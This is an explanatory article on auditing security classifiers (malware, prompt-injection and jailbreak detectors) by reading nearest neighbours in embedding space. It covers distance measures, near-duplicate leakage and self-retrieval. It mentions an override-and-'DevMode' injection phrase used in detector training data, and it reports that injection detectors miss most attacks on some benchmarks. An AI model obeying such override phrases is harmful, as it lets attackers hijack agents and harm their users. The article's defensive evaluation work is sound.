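# Using nearest neighbours in embedding space to audit what a security classifier has learned

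## What is a nearest-neighbour audit, and what can it ask of a security classifier?

A security classifier is a model that labels an input as malicious or benign, or that names its attack type or malware family. The input can be a program, a phone app, source code, network traffic or a prompt to a language model. Developers usually train such a model on labelled examples instead of writing its rules by hand, so nobody can learn what it reacts to just by reading it. A nearest-neighbour audit is one way to find out. It uses an embedding space, where a trained model places inputs that it treats alike near one another. An auditor takes a sample, finds the labelled examples closest to it in that space, and reads them.

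Suppose a malware detector correctly flags an app, and the app's ten closest training examples are rebuilds of that same app. The correct result is then weak evidence that the detector would catch anything new. The evidence would be stronger if the ten neighbours were unrelated malicious apps that all send text messages to premium numbers.

### Three kinds of security classifier

A malware detector classifies files as malicious or benign. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides features and labels for more than 3.2 million files in six formats, first submitted to the scanning service VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. The features are up to 2,568 numbers per file, describing properties such as its size, the entries in its headers and whether certain strings occur in it. A file is labelled malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products detect it, and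 benign if none detects it in a re-scan at least 30 days after its first submission.

A prompt-injection detector protects an application that runs on a large language model. Such an application combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and perhaps a web page or an email into one prompt. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits this combination of untrusted input with a prompt written by a more trusted party. The injection is direct if the attacker enters it as the user, and indirect if the attacker plants it in something the model will read later, such as a calendar entry. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) studies small classifiers that detect indirect injections. They screen the output of every tool an AI agent uses and remove whatever looks like an injection before it reaches the agent. In August 2026 the non-profit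 OWASP ranked prompt injection as the top security risk for language-model applications for the third year in a row, although recorded incidents remain few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack that aims to get around restrictions on a model's outputs, such as its refusal to help with something harmful. Jailbreaks come from the user, so a jailbreak detector reads the user's prompt. One model can detect both jailbreaks and prompt injections. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a compact detector for prompt injections, jailbreaks and obfuscated attacks, trained on 464,092 examples. It is still worth auditing the two attacks separately, because a jailbreak often fills the whole prompt, while an indirect injection may be one sentence in a long, otherwise harmless document. The neighbours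 of that document may resemble it for reasons unrelated to the attack.

### What a test score leaves open

Developers split their labelled data in two. The classifier learns from the training set, and the test set stays out of training so that the developers can measure performance on inputs that should be new. Joyce and colleagues split theirs by date, with the first 52 weeks for training and the last 12 for testing. Results come in a handful of measures:

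- **True-positive rate (TPR)**, or recall: the share of malicious samples that the classifier flags.
- **False-positive rate (FPR)**: the share of benign samples that it flags by mistake.
- **F1**: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of flagged samples that really are malicious.
- **Balanced accuracy**: the average of TPR and 1 − FPR.
- **AUC**: the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR as the threshold for flagging moves; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

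F1 depends on the ratio of malicious to benign samples in the test set. A classifier with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% has an F1 of 0.92 on 100 malicious and 100 benign samples, but 0.75 on 100 malicious and 1,000 benign samples. Its balanced accuracy is 0.925 on both test sets. This matters when an auditor removes suspicious samples from a test set and scores the classifier again, because the removal can change the ratio. Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, report balanced accuracy alongside F1 for this reason.

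None of these measures explains why a score is high, and a detector that scores well on one test can do very badly on another. In Liu's evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, with the FPR held at 1%, a model called PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. It caught only 2.1% of the attacks in AgentDojo, which simulates an agent using tools for tasks such as banking and travel. PIGuard also gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a harmless tool output that confirmed a password change. Its training data contained 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, which helps explain the gap, but a team that had only the BIPIA score could not have predicted the low AgentDojo result.

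### Embeddings and distances

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that the last hidden layer produces can serve as the input's embedding. Only a simple step separates this embedding from the label, so training tends to give similar embeddings to inputs that the classifier labels alike.

An auditor can also compute embeddings with a separate model. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026), a proposal for defending against prompt injection, uses MPNet, which gives prompts with similar meanings similar vectors. An example's nearest neighbours in such an embedding can differ from those in the classifier's own embedding, and only the classifier's own embedding depends on what the classifier learned.

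The labelled examples that the auditor searches make up the index, which is usually the training set. The *k* nearest neighbours of a sample are the *k* examples in the index that lie closest to it, with *k* a small number of the auditor's choosing. "Closest" needs a definition too. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, list three common measures for two embeddings *a* and *b*:

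- The **dot product**, a·b, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The length of an embedding, ‖a‖, is the square root of a·a.
- The **Euclidean distance**, ‖a − b‖, is the straight-line distance between the two points.
- The **cosine similarity**, a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths.

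An example with two numbers per embedding shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the query is (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Candidate | Dot product | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (6, 8) | 50 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| B = (4, 3) | 24 | 1.41 | 0.96 |
| C = (20, 0) | 60 | 17.46 | 0.60 |

For A the dot product is 3×6 + 4×8 = 50 and the length is 10, so the cosine is 50/(5×10) = 1, while the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. For B the dot product is 24, the cosine is 24/(5×5) = 0.96 and the distance is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. The nearest neighbour is therefore A by cosine similarity, B by Euclidean distance and C by dot product. C points in a very different direction and ranks first only because it is long.

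If the auditor first scales every embedding to length 1, all three measures put the candidates in the same order, because the squared Euclidean distance then equals 2 − 2 × the cosine. In the example, the query and A both become (0.6, 0.8), and B is 0.28 away. However, scaling discards the lengths, which may carry information in some models.

### Where the method comes from

Case-based reasoning, a branch of AI much older than today's neural networks, justifies a decision by pointing to a similar past case. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) traces its use for explaining such networks to 1999, when Caruana and colleagues described a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. To explain a prediction, they took the network's hidden-layer values for the patient, computed the Euclidean distance to the values for every training case, and retrieved the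 closest cases, which is the same mechanism the audit uses. They gave no detailed results and reported no trials with users. A Korean group published a related method around the same time, but it compared cases by their input features, weighted by how much each one mattered to the network.

Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, notes that the labels of the *k* neighbours indicate how far to trust a prediction. If they all agree, trust goes up, and if they are mixed, the prediction looks uncertain. This works even when a different kind of model made the prediction, provided that the similarity measure is meaningful, which Hüllermeier considers far from trivial to achieve. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, had already argued that the nearest neighbour alone has shortcomings as an explanation. Keane and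 Kenny found fewer than five papers that had adequately tested whether such cases help people understand a model.

The user of a medical system wants to know whether to accept one prediction, whereas an auditor is looking for faults in the classifier and its data. Keane and Kenny give an example that is close to an audit. A network classifies a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the image's nearest neighbours are training images that look like a 6 but are labelled 0. These neighbours show where to look for the mistake, even though they don't make the prediction more convincing.

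### Why security data is full of close copies

A malware family is a group of malicious programs that analysts attribute to the same code lineage. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) describe how one code base becomes many variants when its developers recompile it, change its configuration, or run it through a tool that rewrites the code without changing its behaviour. Packers, which compress a program and unpack it at run time, can also make related programs look alike. Some families are very large. Joyce and colleagues counted 6,787 families in the training and test sets of *EMBER2024*, and 12 of them account for 34% of the malicious files.

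Members of a family are not always near-duplicates, though. Larson and Leach measured this on MOTIF, a collection of Windows malware, using a distance score that is lower for more similar files. Pairs of programs that looked nearly identical as images had median distances between 1 and 4. Other pairs from the same family had a median of 280, not so far below the 390 for pairs from different families. The term "near-duplicate family" therefore covers only samples that differ slightly, such as rebuilds of one app or prompts from one template.

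Harmless software also comes in many similar versions. For Android apps, Liu and colleagues attribute this to frequent version updates, shared software components, separate releases for different regions, cloning and repackaging, and online builders that produce ready-made apps without coding. The classifier's input format can create further duplicates. Many Android detectors reduce an app to a list of ones and zeros that record which features are present, and two different apps can easily produce the same list. Larson and Leach describe two apps with identical program code that differ only in a signing certificate and a version string. Their file hashes (digital fingerprints of the whole file) differ, so the usual check for duplicates keeps both. In MalNet-Tiny, 14.9% of test images matched a training image pixel for pixel, even though the dataset's creators had removed repeated file hashes.

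Removing near-duplicates helps only among the files that are compared with each other. Joyce and colleagues dropped files that were too similar to one they had already chosen from the same week. They didn't compare files across weeks, so a test file may still have a near-copy in the training set.

With prompts, the copied part tends to be the attack phrase. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes synthetic data whose generator placed a limited set of attacks in varied documents. In the most similar pair of test and training texts, the same command to override earlier instructions and enter a "DevMode" appeared in a paper abstract and in a list of symptoms. The pair scored only 0.39 out of 1 on a measure of shared short text sequences, because the documents had little else in common. A check that compares whole texts would treat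 the two as distinct, even though they contain the same attack.

### Three explanations for a high score

Suppose a detector classifies 98% of its test set correctly. It may have learned a general rule based on something that attacks have in common and harmless inputs lack. If so, the neighbours of a flagged sample should be malicious but varied, drawn from several families, templates and source datasets, and an auditor who reads them should be able to name a shared feature related to the attack. The detector should also stay accurate on test samples that have no very close neighbour in the training set.

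If the classifier had instead memorised a family of near-duplicates, the closest neighbours would have a cosine similarity near 1 and would read like the sample with a name or version number changed. Most of them would come from one family or template. Accuracy would be high on test samples that have such copies and would drop on those whose nearest neighbour is far away.

The remaining possibility is a source shortcut, a feature that reveals which dataset a sample came from and predicts the label only for that reason. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the benign apps come mainly from one app market and the malicious apps mainly from others, so a model may learn to tell the markets apart. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) treats such shortcuts as a general pitfall of the field and names biased sampling as a common cause. If a classifier relied on one, neighbours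 would share a market, a file format or a style of writing, but no common attack. The most useful samples to check are exceptions, such as a harmless app from a market that supplied mostly malware. Its neighbours would be malicious, and the detector would probably flag it.

Neighbour label agreement, the share of a sample's neighbours that carry the label the classifier gave it, can't distinguish these explanations because it would be high under all of them. The auditor has to read the neighbours and check where each one came from. Even then, more than one explanation may hold, since a detector that has learned a sound general rule will also get the near-copies right. For example, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that 21.3% of the 1,964 test prompts in the safety benchmark Aegis-2.0 overlapped with the training data. When the developers removed 199 exact matches, F1 went from 0.8229 to 0.8230,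 so the exact copies had evidently not raised the score. It is harder to say whether the looser matches had, because more than half of the roughly 418 overlapping prompts stayed in.

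## Which embedding and which distance should the audit use?

For a neural classifier, a sensible default is to search by cosine similarity in the last hidden layer, and to search again in a space that doesn't depend on the classifier. The first search shows which inputs the classifier treats alike, and the second shows which inputs resemble each other.

Suppose an attacker takes a harmless email from a bank and inserts one sentence of instructions for an AI agent. A general-purpose text encoder will probably place the original and altered emails close together, because most of their text is the same. A working prompt-injection detector has to separate them. It is therefore normal for the harmless email to be the attack's nearest neighbour in the encoder's embedding space, but the same result in the detector's own embedding space is a warning sign.

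*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, noting that similarity scores reflect the model's own representation if the search uses the encoder that feeds into the prediction. Even then, the paper treats the results as evidence of similarity, not causation.

To measure how much the choice matters, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, fine-tuned seven language models on five datasets and ranked training documents with 12 methods. The methods used four kinds of information: gradients (explained below), the model's internal states, independent embedding models, and word overlap. They then tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was consistently above 75%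 only between methods that used the same kind of information. Between methods that used different kinds, it exceeded 65% only for word overlap and independent embeddings. Independent embeddings therefore predicted rankings based on word overlap better than rankings based on the model's own states. These models generated text, and Schoenegger and Roth note that simpler classifiers may behave differently. Still, the result is a good reason not to substitute an independent encoder for the classifier's own embedding space.

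An auditor can choose among five kinds of space:

| Space | What makes two samples close | What the neighbours are evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Raw features or bytes | Similar inputs | The data |
| The classifier's hidden layers | Similar values inside the network | The classifier |
| Shared leaves in a tree ensemble | The same path through many decision trees | The classifier, if it is that ensemble |
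| An embedding trained for similarity | Whatever its training labels defined as similar | The data, from that point of view |
| A general-purpose encoder | Similar meaning or content | The data |

The classifier must give the same score to two apps with identical raw feature lists. When the lists differ, comparing them doesn't show which differences affect the score.

The most useful samples to read are often those whose neighbours differ between two spaces. Two programs may be close together in the last hidden layer but far apart in raw features. The classifier then treats quite different inputs alike, either because it has found something they share or because it relies on a shortcut. If two near-copies are far apart in the hidden layer, the small difference between them has a large effect on the classifier.

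### Three tests of similarity measures

Hanawa and colleagues compared 14 ways of ranking training examples by their relevance to a test sample. They proposed three minimum requirements:

- In the model randomisation test, they ranked the training examples once with a trained model and once with a copy whose parameters were random. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the measure ignores what the model learned.
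- In the identical class test, the top-ranked training example should carry the label that the model predicted for the test sample.
- In the identical subclass test, they randomly merged the original classes into two groups and trained a model to tell only the groups apart. The top-ranked example should still come from the same original class as the test sample.

They used six datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR10), questions (TREC), news items (AGNews) and two tables of measurements (Vehicle and Segment). The models were logistic regressions and fairly small neural networks. For each test they trained a model ten times and drew 500 test samples each time. These are the average success rates for seven of the 14 measures:

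| Measure | Randomisation test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, raw input | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Euclidean, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers together | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product, gradients | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
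| Cosine, gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. The gradient for an example lists the rate at which the loss on that example changes with each parameter. Two examples have a high gradient cosine if training on either would push the parameters in a similar direction. Hanawa and colleagues recommended gradient cosine because it was the only measure that did well on all three tests.

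Last-layer cosine passed the randomisation test less cleanly than the table suggests. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.60 on Segment and 0.24 on MNIST, whereas unrelated rankings should stay within about 0.09 of zero. Some of the similarity in a last hidden layer can therefore come from the inputs and the network's design rather than its training. An auditor can check this by repeating the search with an untrained copy of the classifier. Neighbours that appear in both searches are weak evidence of what the classifier learned.

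The subclass test most closely resembles malware detection, because malware families are subclasses for a detector that learns only to separate malicious from benign files. A measure would pass there if a file's nearest neighbour belonged to the same family. Last-layer cosine did hardly better on this test than cosine on the raw input, probably because the last layer can discard detail that the label doesn't require. On CIFAR10, with the larger of two neural networks, last-layer cosine passed the identical class test every time when the network had learned all ten classes, but when the network had learned only the two merged groups, the nearest example came from the right original class only 32% of the time.

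The analogy has limits. Hanawa and colleagues merged classes at random, so cats and trucks could share a label, whereas malware families may have behaviour in common. Their largest datasets also had only ten original classes, while a malware dataset can have more than a thousand families.

An auditor usually reads several neighbours, and the results get worse further down the list. Hanawa and colleagues also required all ten nearest examples to have the predicted label. With a small network on CIFAR10, last-layer cosine met this requirement for 33% of test samples and gradient cosine for 92%. In the ten-example version of the subclass test, the network had learned only the merged groups, and all ten examples had to come from the right original class. Neither measure achieved this for more than 1% of test samples. Last-layer cosine did better on Segment, where it found the right subclass 93%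 of the time, compared with 81% for gradient cosine.

### Why the dot product favours long embeddings

The dot product of a query and a candidate is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The query's length is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on each candidate's length times its cosine. In the earlier example with the query (3, 4), the long candidate C ranked above A because 20 × 0.60 = 12 is greater than 10 × 1.00 = 10.

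Hanawa and colleagues found that this happens in practice. Only a few training images had gradients of extreme length, but dot-product measures repeatedly ranked them as most similar to test images of all classes. Such an image is a hub, a point that appears among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. Dividing by the lengths fixed the gradient measure, raising its success rate on the identical class test from 0.701 to 0.996.

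Cosine is a safer choice than the dot product, which works well on some datasets and badly on others, because few auditors will know in advance which kind they have. In the last hidden layer, the dot product slightly beat cosine on the identical class test for TREC and AGNews, but on Segment it succeeded only 17% of the time, against 97% for cosine.

### What gradient cosine does with two labels

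Gradient cosine has a drawback for security classifiers that the average scores hide. Hanawa and colleagues showed that, for a linear classifier, it is the product of two cosines:

gradient cosine = cos(*r*, *r*′) × cos(*x*, *x*′)

Here *x* and *x*′ are the two inputs, and *r* and *r*′ are the prediction errors, meaning the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. With only two labels, cos(*r*, *r*′) is +1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ, because the error on a malicious example always points the opposite way to the error on a benign one.

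Suppose the auditor's query is a file that the detector flagged, and the training set contains a near-copy labelled "benign". The input cosine is 0.99. Because the labels differ, the gradient cosine is −0.99, so ranking by it puts the near-copy last. Yet the near-copy may well be the most important training example for this audit, since it points to a wrong label or a wrong prediction. In a deep network, the label flips the sign in the same way, but the gradient cosine compares gradients of the classifier's score instead of inputs.

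The near-perfect result on the identical class test is therefore partly built into the measure. Hanawa and colleagues wanted explanations that users would find convincing, and a neighbour with the wrong label makes an explanation look broken, but that neighbour may be what an auditor is looking for. Neighbour label agreement also means little when the ranking already depends on the labels. An auditor who still wants to use gradients can compare the gradients of the classifier's score, which don't depend on the training label.

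Later evaluations support part of the original recommendation. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) repeated the class and subclass tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a closely related gradient measure. The measure found the right subclass for 97.5% of test images on MNIST and, in an approximate version, for 84.1% on CIFAR-10. Another test in the paper is encouraging for an auditor who suspects a source shortcut. The researchers added the same artificial mark to some training images of one class, so that a model could learn the mark as a shortcut, and then took marked test images that the model wrongly assigned to that class. The top-ranked training example also carried the mark in 97.7% of cases on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10, where only 72 images were usable.

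The same gradient measure was poor at finding wrong labels. Yolcu and colleagues changed some training labels at random, ranked the training examples by their total relevance to the test set, and scored how early the altered ones appeared. The measure scored 0.03 on MNIST and 0.276 on CIFAR-10, where a random order would score 0.5, so it ranked the altered examples later than a random order would. This test ranked the whole training set instead of finding one sample's neighbours, but an auditor still shouldn't rely on gradient similarity to expose labelling errors.

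The exact calculation is also slow, taking about nine minutes for one MNIST image and more than an hour and a half for one CIFAR-10 image. The approximation, which compresses the gradients, took a fraction of a second but used more than 5 GB of extra memory on CIFAR-10. The last hidden layer needs no approximation, because the classifier computes it anyway.

Gradient cosine is still used, for example in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which cites the three tests as the main reason. However, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *DATE-LM*, on a test closer to security. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations in a language model's training data, then searched for them using other unsafe examples. Some of the unsafe examples came from JailbreakBench, a collection of jailbreak requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, similarity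 between hidden states found the unsafe examples more reliably than gradient similarity did. Performance dropped substantially when the harmless data included toxic requests that the assistant had refused, since these look much like the unsafe examples. They concluded that no method was best across all their tasks.

### Counting disagreement layer by layer

An auditor can use more than one of a network's hidden layers. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) finds the *k* training examples nearest to an input separately in each layer. For each possible label, it counts the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. The higher the count, the worse that label fits the training data.

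Suppose a malware detector with four hidden layers flags an app, and the auditor sets *k* to 10. From the first layer to the last, the app has 9, 8, 2 and 0 benign neighbours. Across the four layers, 9 + 8 + 2 + 0 = 19 neighbours count against the label "malicious", and 1 + 2 + 8 + 10 = 21 count against "benign". A search in the last layer alone would have found ten malicious neighbours and no sign of a problem.

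Whether 19 is a lot depends on the network, so the method compares it with the counts for labelled samples that the developers kept out of training. For each of these samples, it counts the neighbours whose labels differ from the sample's correct label. If 20 of 1,000 such samples have 19 or more disagreeing neighbours, the label "malicious" gets a value of 20/1,000 = 0.02. The method predicts the label with the highest value, and that value is the prediction's credibility. Low credibility means that the training data offer little support for the prediction, even if it is right.

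The layer where the neighbours change from mostly benign to mostly malicious is a good place to start an audit. Neighbours in early layers need some caution because they may reflect the input much more than anything the classifier has learned. When Hanawa and colleagues joined all hidden layers into one embedding, the rankings from the trained and the random network had a correlation of 0.78 on MNIST.

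### Shared leaves in a tree-based detector

Many malware detectors have no hidden layers because they are ensembles of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a file's features until the file reaches an end point, called a leaf. Each leaf holds a number, and the classifier adds the numbers from the leaves the file reaches to get its score.

Corlătescu, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *EMBERSim*, used the leaves to measure similarity between Windows programs. If an ensemble has *T* trees, and two files end up in leaves *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ of tree *i*, then

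leaf similarity = (1/*T*) × (number of trees in which *x*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ)

Suppose a classifier has four trees. If one file reaches leaves 3, 7, 2 and 5 and another reaches leaves 3, 7, 4 and 5, their similarity is 3/4 because they share a leaf in three of the four trees. This measure depends on the classifier because training determined the splits in each tree. It gives every tree the same weight, although some trees affect the classifier's score more than others.

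Corlătescu and colleagues trained an ensemble of 2,048 trees to separate malicious from benign files in the 2018 version of EMBER, an earlier dataset in the same series as *EMBER2024*. The ensemble reached an AUC of 0.9966 on the test set. To see whether the neighbours were also related, they used AVClass, which standardises the names antivirus products give to malware, and found 1,219 family names in the dataset. A neighbour counted as an exact match if its ranked list of family names was the same as the query's. This is close to an identical subclass test for malware, since the ensemble was trained only on the malicious and benign labels.

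They ran the search in two ways, with 100,000 malicious and 100,000 benign queries each time. The table gives the average share of exact matches for the malicious queries:

| Queries | Index | Nearest neighbour | Nearest 10 | Nearest 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test files | Training and test files | 0.960 | 0.730 | 0.641 |
| Unlabelled files | Training files only | 0.717 | 0.681 | 0.612 |

### Did the test files find themselves?

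The first row looks much better at the top of the list, but its index contained the queries. A file always reaches the same leaves as itself, so its similarity to itself is 1 and no other file can rank above it. Finding a query because it was left in the index is an error called self-retrieval. Corlătescu and colleagues don't mention removing each query from its own results. Elsewhere they describe an index that ends in October 2018, before the test period, but their definition of this experiment includes the test files.

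The published average is 0.730 for the nearest ten neighbours and 0.960 for the first, so neighbours 2 to 10 must average (10 × 0.730 − 0.960) / 9 ≈ 0.70. The same calculation for the unlabelled files gives 0.68. The gap between the two sets of averages is therefore 0.24 for the first neighbour but less than 0.03 for the next nine, and it stays that small through the rest of the top 100. A real advantage of one index over the other should have improved the result for the second neighbour nearly as much as for the first.

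Two more results support the same conclusion. Every test file had the same malicious or benign label as its nearest neighbour. Corlătescu and colleagues got the same perfect result on DREBIN, a set of Android apps, where the classifier was weaker (an AUC of 0.95) and the test files were again in the index. They had expected test queries to be harder than training queries, because the test files are newer than the training data.

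Self-retrieval is therefore the most likely explanation for most of the gap, but this is an inference from averages. It also doesn't fully explain the 0.960, since a search that always returned the query itself would score 1.000. Ties may account for the difference, because a near-copy can reach the same leaves as the query, appear first, and have a slightly different list of family names. The two sets of queries also contain different files, which could affect the comparison. For an auditor who wants to know how often leaf similarity finds a relative of a new file, 0.717 is the more credible figure.

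### Fuzzy hashes against learned embeddings

Analysts have long used fuzzy hashes to find related files. A fuzzy hash such as ssdeep turns blocks of bytes into a short string that, unlike an ordinary file hash, stays similar when the file changes a little. It needs no training and depends only on the file's bytes.

Prasad and Chawla (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection*, compared ssdeep with several embeddings on the same 2018 EMBER data. One embedding came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses each file's features to eight numbers and learns to reconstruct them without seeing any labels. Another was a 128-number hidden layer of a neural malware detector. They also tested the leaves of a 100-tree ensemble. These are the shares of neighbours that had the query's malicious or benign label:

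| Space | Nearest neighbour | Nearest 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ssdeep | 66% | 40% |
| Autoencoder | 89% | 79% |
| Tree leaves | 89% | 72% |
| Tree leaves, with AVClass names among the features | 99% | 98% |
| Hidden layer of the neural detector | 96% | 95% |

The ssdeep row is weaker evidence than it looks. Prasad and Chawla write that they couldn't compare ssdeep directly because EMBER contains extracted features, not the files themselves. Their ssdeep figures are identical to those in *EMBERSim*. *EMBERSim* counted a neighbour only if it had the right label and a similarity above zero, so a file with no recognisable relatives scored zero. The 40% therefore partly reflects how rarely ssdeep finds a hundred similar files. An auditor looking for near-copies may prefer a method that can return no matches, because an embedding search always returns a nearest neighbour, however distant.

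The tree ensemble was more accurate than the neural network (97.8% against 96.0%), but the neural network's embedding had purer neighbourhoods, meaning that neighbours shared a label more often. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a classifier's embedding space will be easy to search. We should also expect high label agreement in a detector's last hidden layer, whether or not the neighbours are related to the query in any other way.

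Prasad and Chawla offer a different explanation for the near-perfect label agreement in *EMBERSim*, which is that the features included AVClass names. These names exist almost only for malicious files, so a classifier can use their presence to predict the label. When Prasad and Chawla added the names to the features, label agreement rose to a similar level. But Corlătescu and colleagues say in *EMBERSim* that they kept EMBER's conventional features and used AVClass to evaluate the neighbours. Self-retrieval, where a query returns itself as its nearest neighbour, is a simpler explanation for the perfect first neighbour. It can't explain the whole difference, because it adds at most one correct neighbour per query. *EMBERSim* reported about 95 matching labels in the nearest 100, while Prasad and Chawla found 72 without the names. *EMBERSim*'s much larger ensemble may have contributed, but neither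 paper tests that.

Prasad and Chawla also measured how well each space separates malware families, this time using classifiers trained to recognise the 200 most common families. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when samples lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. The neural embedding scored 0.33 and the tree leaves −0.47. They applied Euclidean distance to the leaf numbers so that every method used the same measure. This puts the trees at a disadvantage because a leaf number is an arbitrary label. Leaves 7 and 40 are 33 apart and leaves 7 and 8 are 1 apart, but in both cases the distance should reflect only that the two files landed in different leaves. For a tree ensemble, an auditor should instead count how many leaves two files share.

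### Embeddings trained for similarity

A model can also learn an embedding specifically for comparison, which is called metric learning. Rudd, Krisiloff and colleagues (2022) did this for Windows programs in *Efficient Malware Analysis Using Metric Embeddings*. They ran CAPA, a tool that examines a program's code and lists its capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network. They then grouped programs with similar lists and trained a network to turn each program's 2,381 features into 32 numbers, so that programs from the same group would lie close together.

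One of their two training objectives, the contrastive loss, works on pairs of programs. If both programs belong to the same group, the loss is the distance *D* between their embeddings. Otherwise it is 10 − *D*, or zero if they are at least 10 apart. A matching pair at distance 3 has a loss of 3, and a mismatched pair at distance 4 has a loss of 6, so training pulls the first pair together and pushes the second apart. The other objective compares whole rankings, which lets the network learn that some lists of capabilities are more alike than others. Using both objectives together worked best on most tasks.

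The 32-number embedding kept most of the information needed to detect malware. On SOREL-20M, a much larger dataset, a classifier using only the embedding had an AUC of 0.976, compared with 0.981 for one using all the features. The embedding was less reliable for finer distinctions. A classifier built on it recognised ransomware with an AUC of 0.978, but packed files with only 0.779. On EMBER, no version matched the detector that used all the features.

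Neighbours in this space should be programs with similar capabilities, which makes them easier to interpret than neighbours in a detector's last layer. An auditor could use them to check whether a flagged program does the same things as known malware, but they don't show why a separate detector flagged it. Rudd and colleagues also split each group into malicious and benign programs when they drew training examples, so the space may separate a malicious program from a harmless one with the same capabilities. The auditor would want to find that harmless program. If the detector takes the embedding as its input, as in their experiments, two programs with identical embeddings must receive the same score, so the neighbours do show which differences the detector cannot use.

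## How is the audit carried out, step by step?

The auditor first decides what question the audit should answer, because that determines which samples to search with. An auditor who doubts a test score has to search with the whole test set, while one who wants to know why the classifier flagged a particular file may need only that file.

1. Write down the question and choose the queries to fit it. For a doubtful test score, use all the test samples. For a suspected source shortcut, use samples whose label is unusual for their source.
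2. Build the index from the training set. Store each example's label, malware family or prompt template, source dataset and date, and keep the original so that somebody can read it.
3. Remove exact copies within the index, because they would fill the list of neighbours with one example. Count the test samples that have an exact copy in the training set and report them separately. If a query is itself in the index, exclude it from its own results to avoid self-retrieval.
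4. Compute the embeddings and divide each one by its length.
5. Find the *k* nearest neighbours of each query by cosine similarity, with an exact search if the index is small enough.
6. Record the similarities and what the neighbours have in common.
7. Choose a threshold for "close", split the test samples into those with and without a close neighbour, and score the classifier on each group.
8. Read pairs of queries and neighbours, including a random sample as well as the most striking ones.

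Step 4 is simple when the classifier reduces a file to one list of numbers. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026), for example, scales its malware embeddings to length 1 and can then rank them by dot product. Long texts need more care because a single malicious sentence can get lost in them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open language models, describes a solution used to search training data for benchmark questions. It cuts each text into 512-byte windows that start 256 bytes apart, and takes the highest cosine similarity between any window of one text and any window of the other. It also removes boilerplate shared across a whole dataset, which would otherwise make unrelated prompts look alike.

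The choice of *k* can change the result a great deal. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the language model Olmo 3 for reworded duplicates of benchmark problems. The closest match was a duplicate for 28.4% of the problems from the programming site CodeForces, while the 100 closest matches included one for 75.9%.

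### What to record for each query

Here is an invented result for an app that a detector flagged as malicious, with *k* set to 5:

| Neighbour | Cosine similarity | Label | Family | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | Malicious | A | Market 1 |
| 2 | 0.96 | Malicious | A | Market 1 |
| 3 | 0.95 | Malicious | A | Market 1 |
| 4 | 0.81 | Malicious | B | Market 1 |
| 5 | 0.79 | Benign | None | Market 2 |

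The top similarity is 0.97, and the gap to the next neighbour is 0.97 − 0.96 = 0.01. Neighbour label agreement is 4/5 = 0.8. Family purity, the share of neighbours in their most common family, is 3/5 = 0.6. Source purity, the same measure for source datasets, is 4/5 = 0.8.

A large gap after the first neighbour suggests a single close copy. A small gap is harder to interpret, because it occurs both when a query has several copies and when it has none. In this example the big drop comes after the third neighbour, so the whole list of similarities is worth keeping. Small gaps are common in security data. *FLASH* (2017), a paper on fast similarity search, reports an average similarity of 0.972 for the nearest neighbour and 0.966 for the second in webspam, a dataset of spam web pages.

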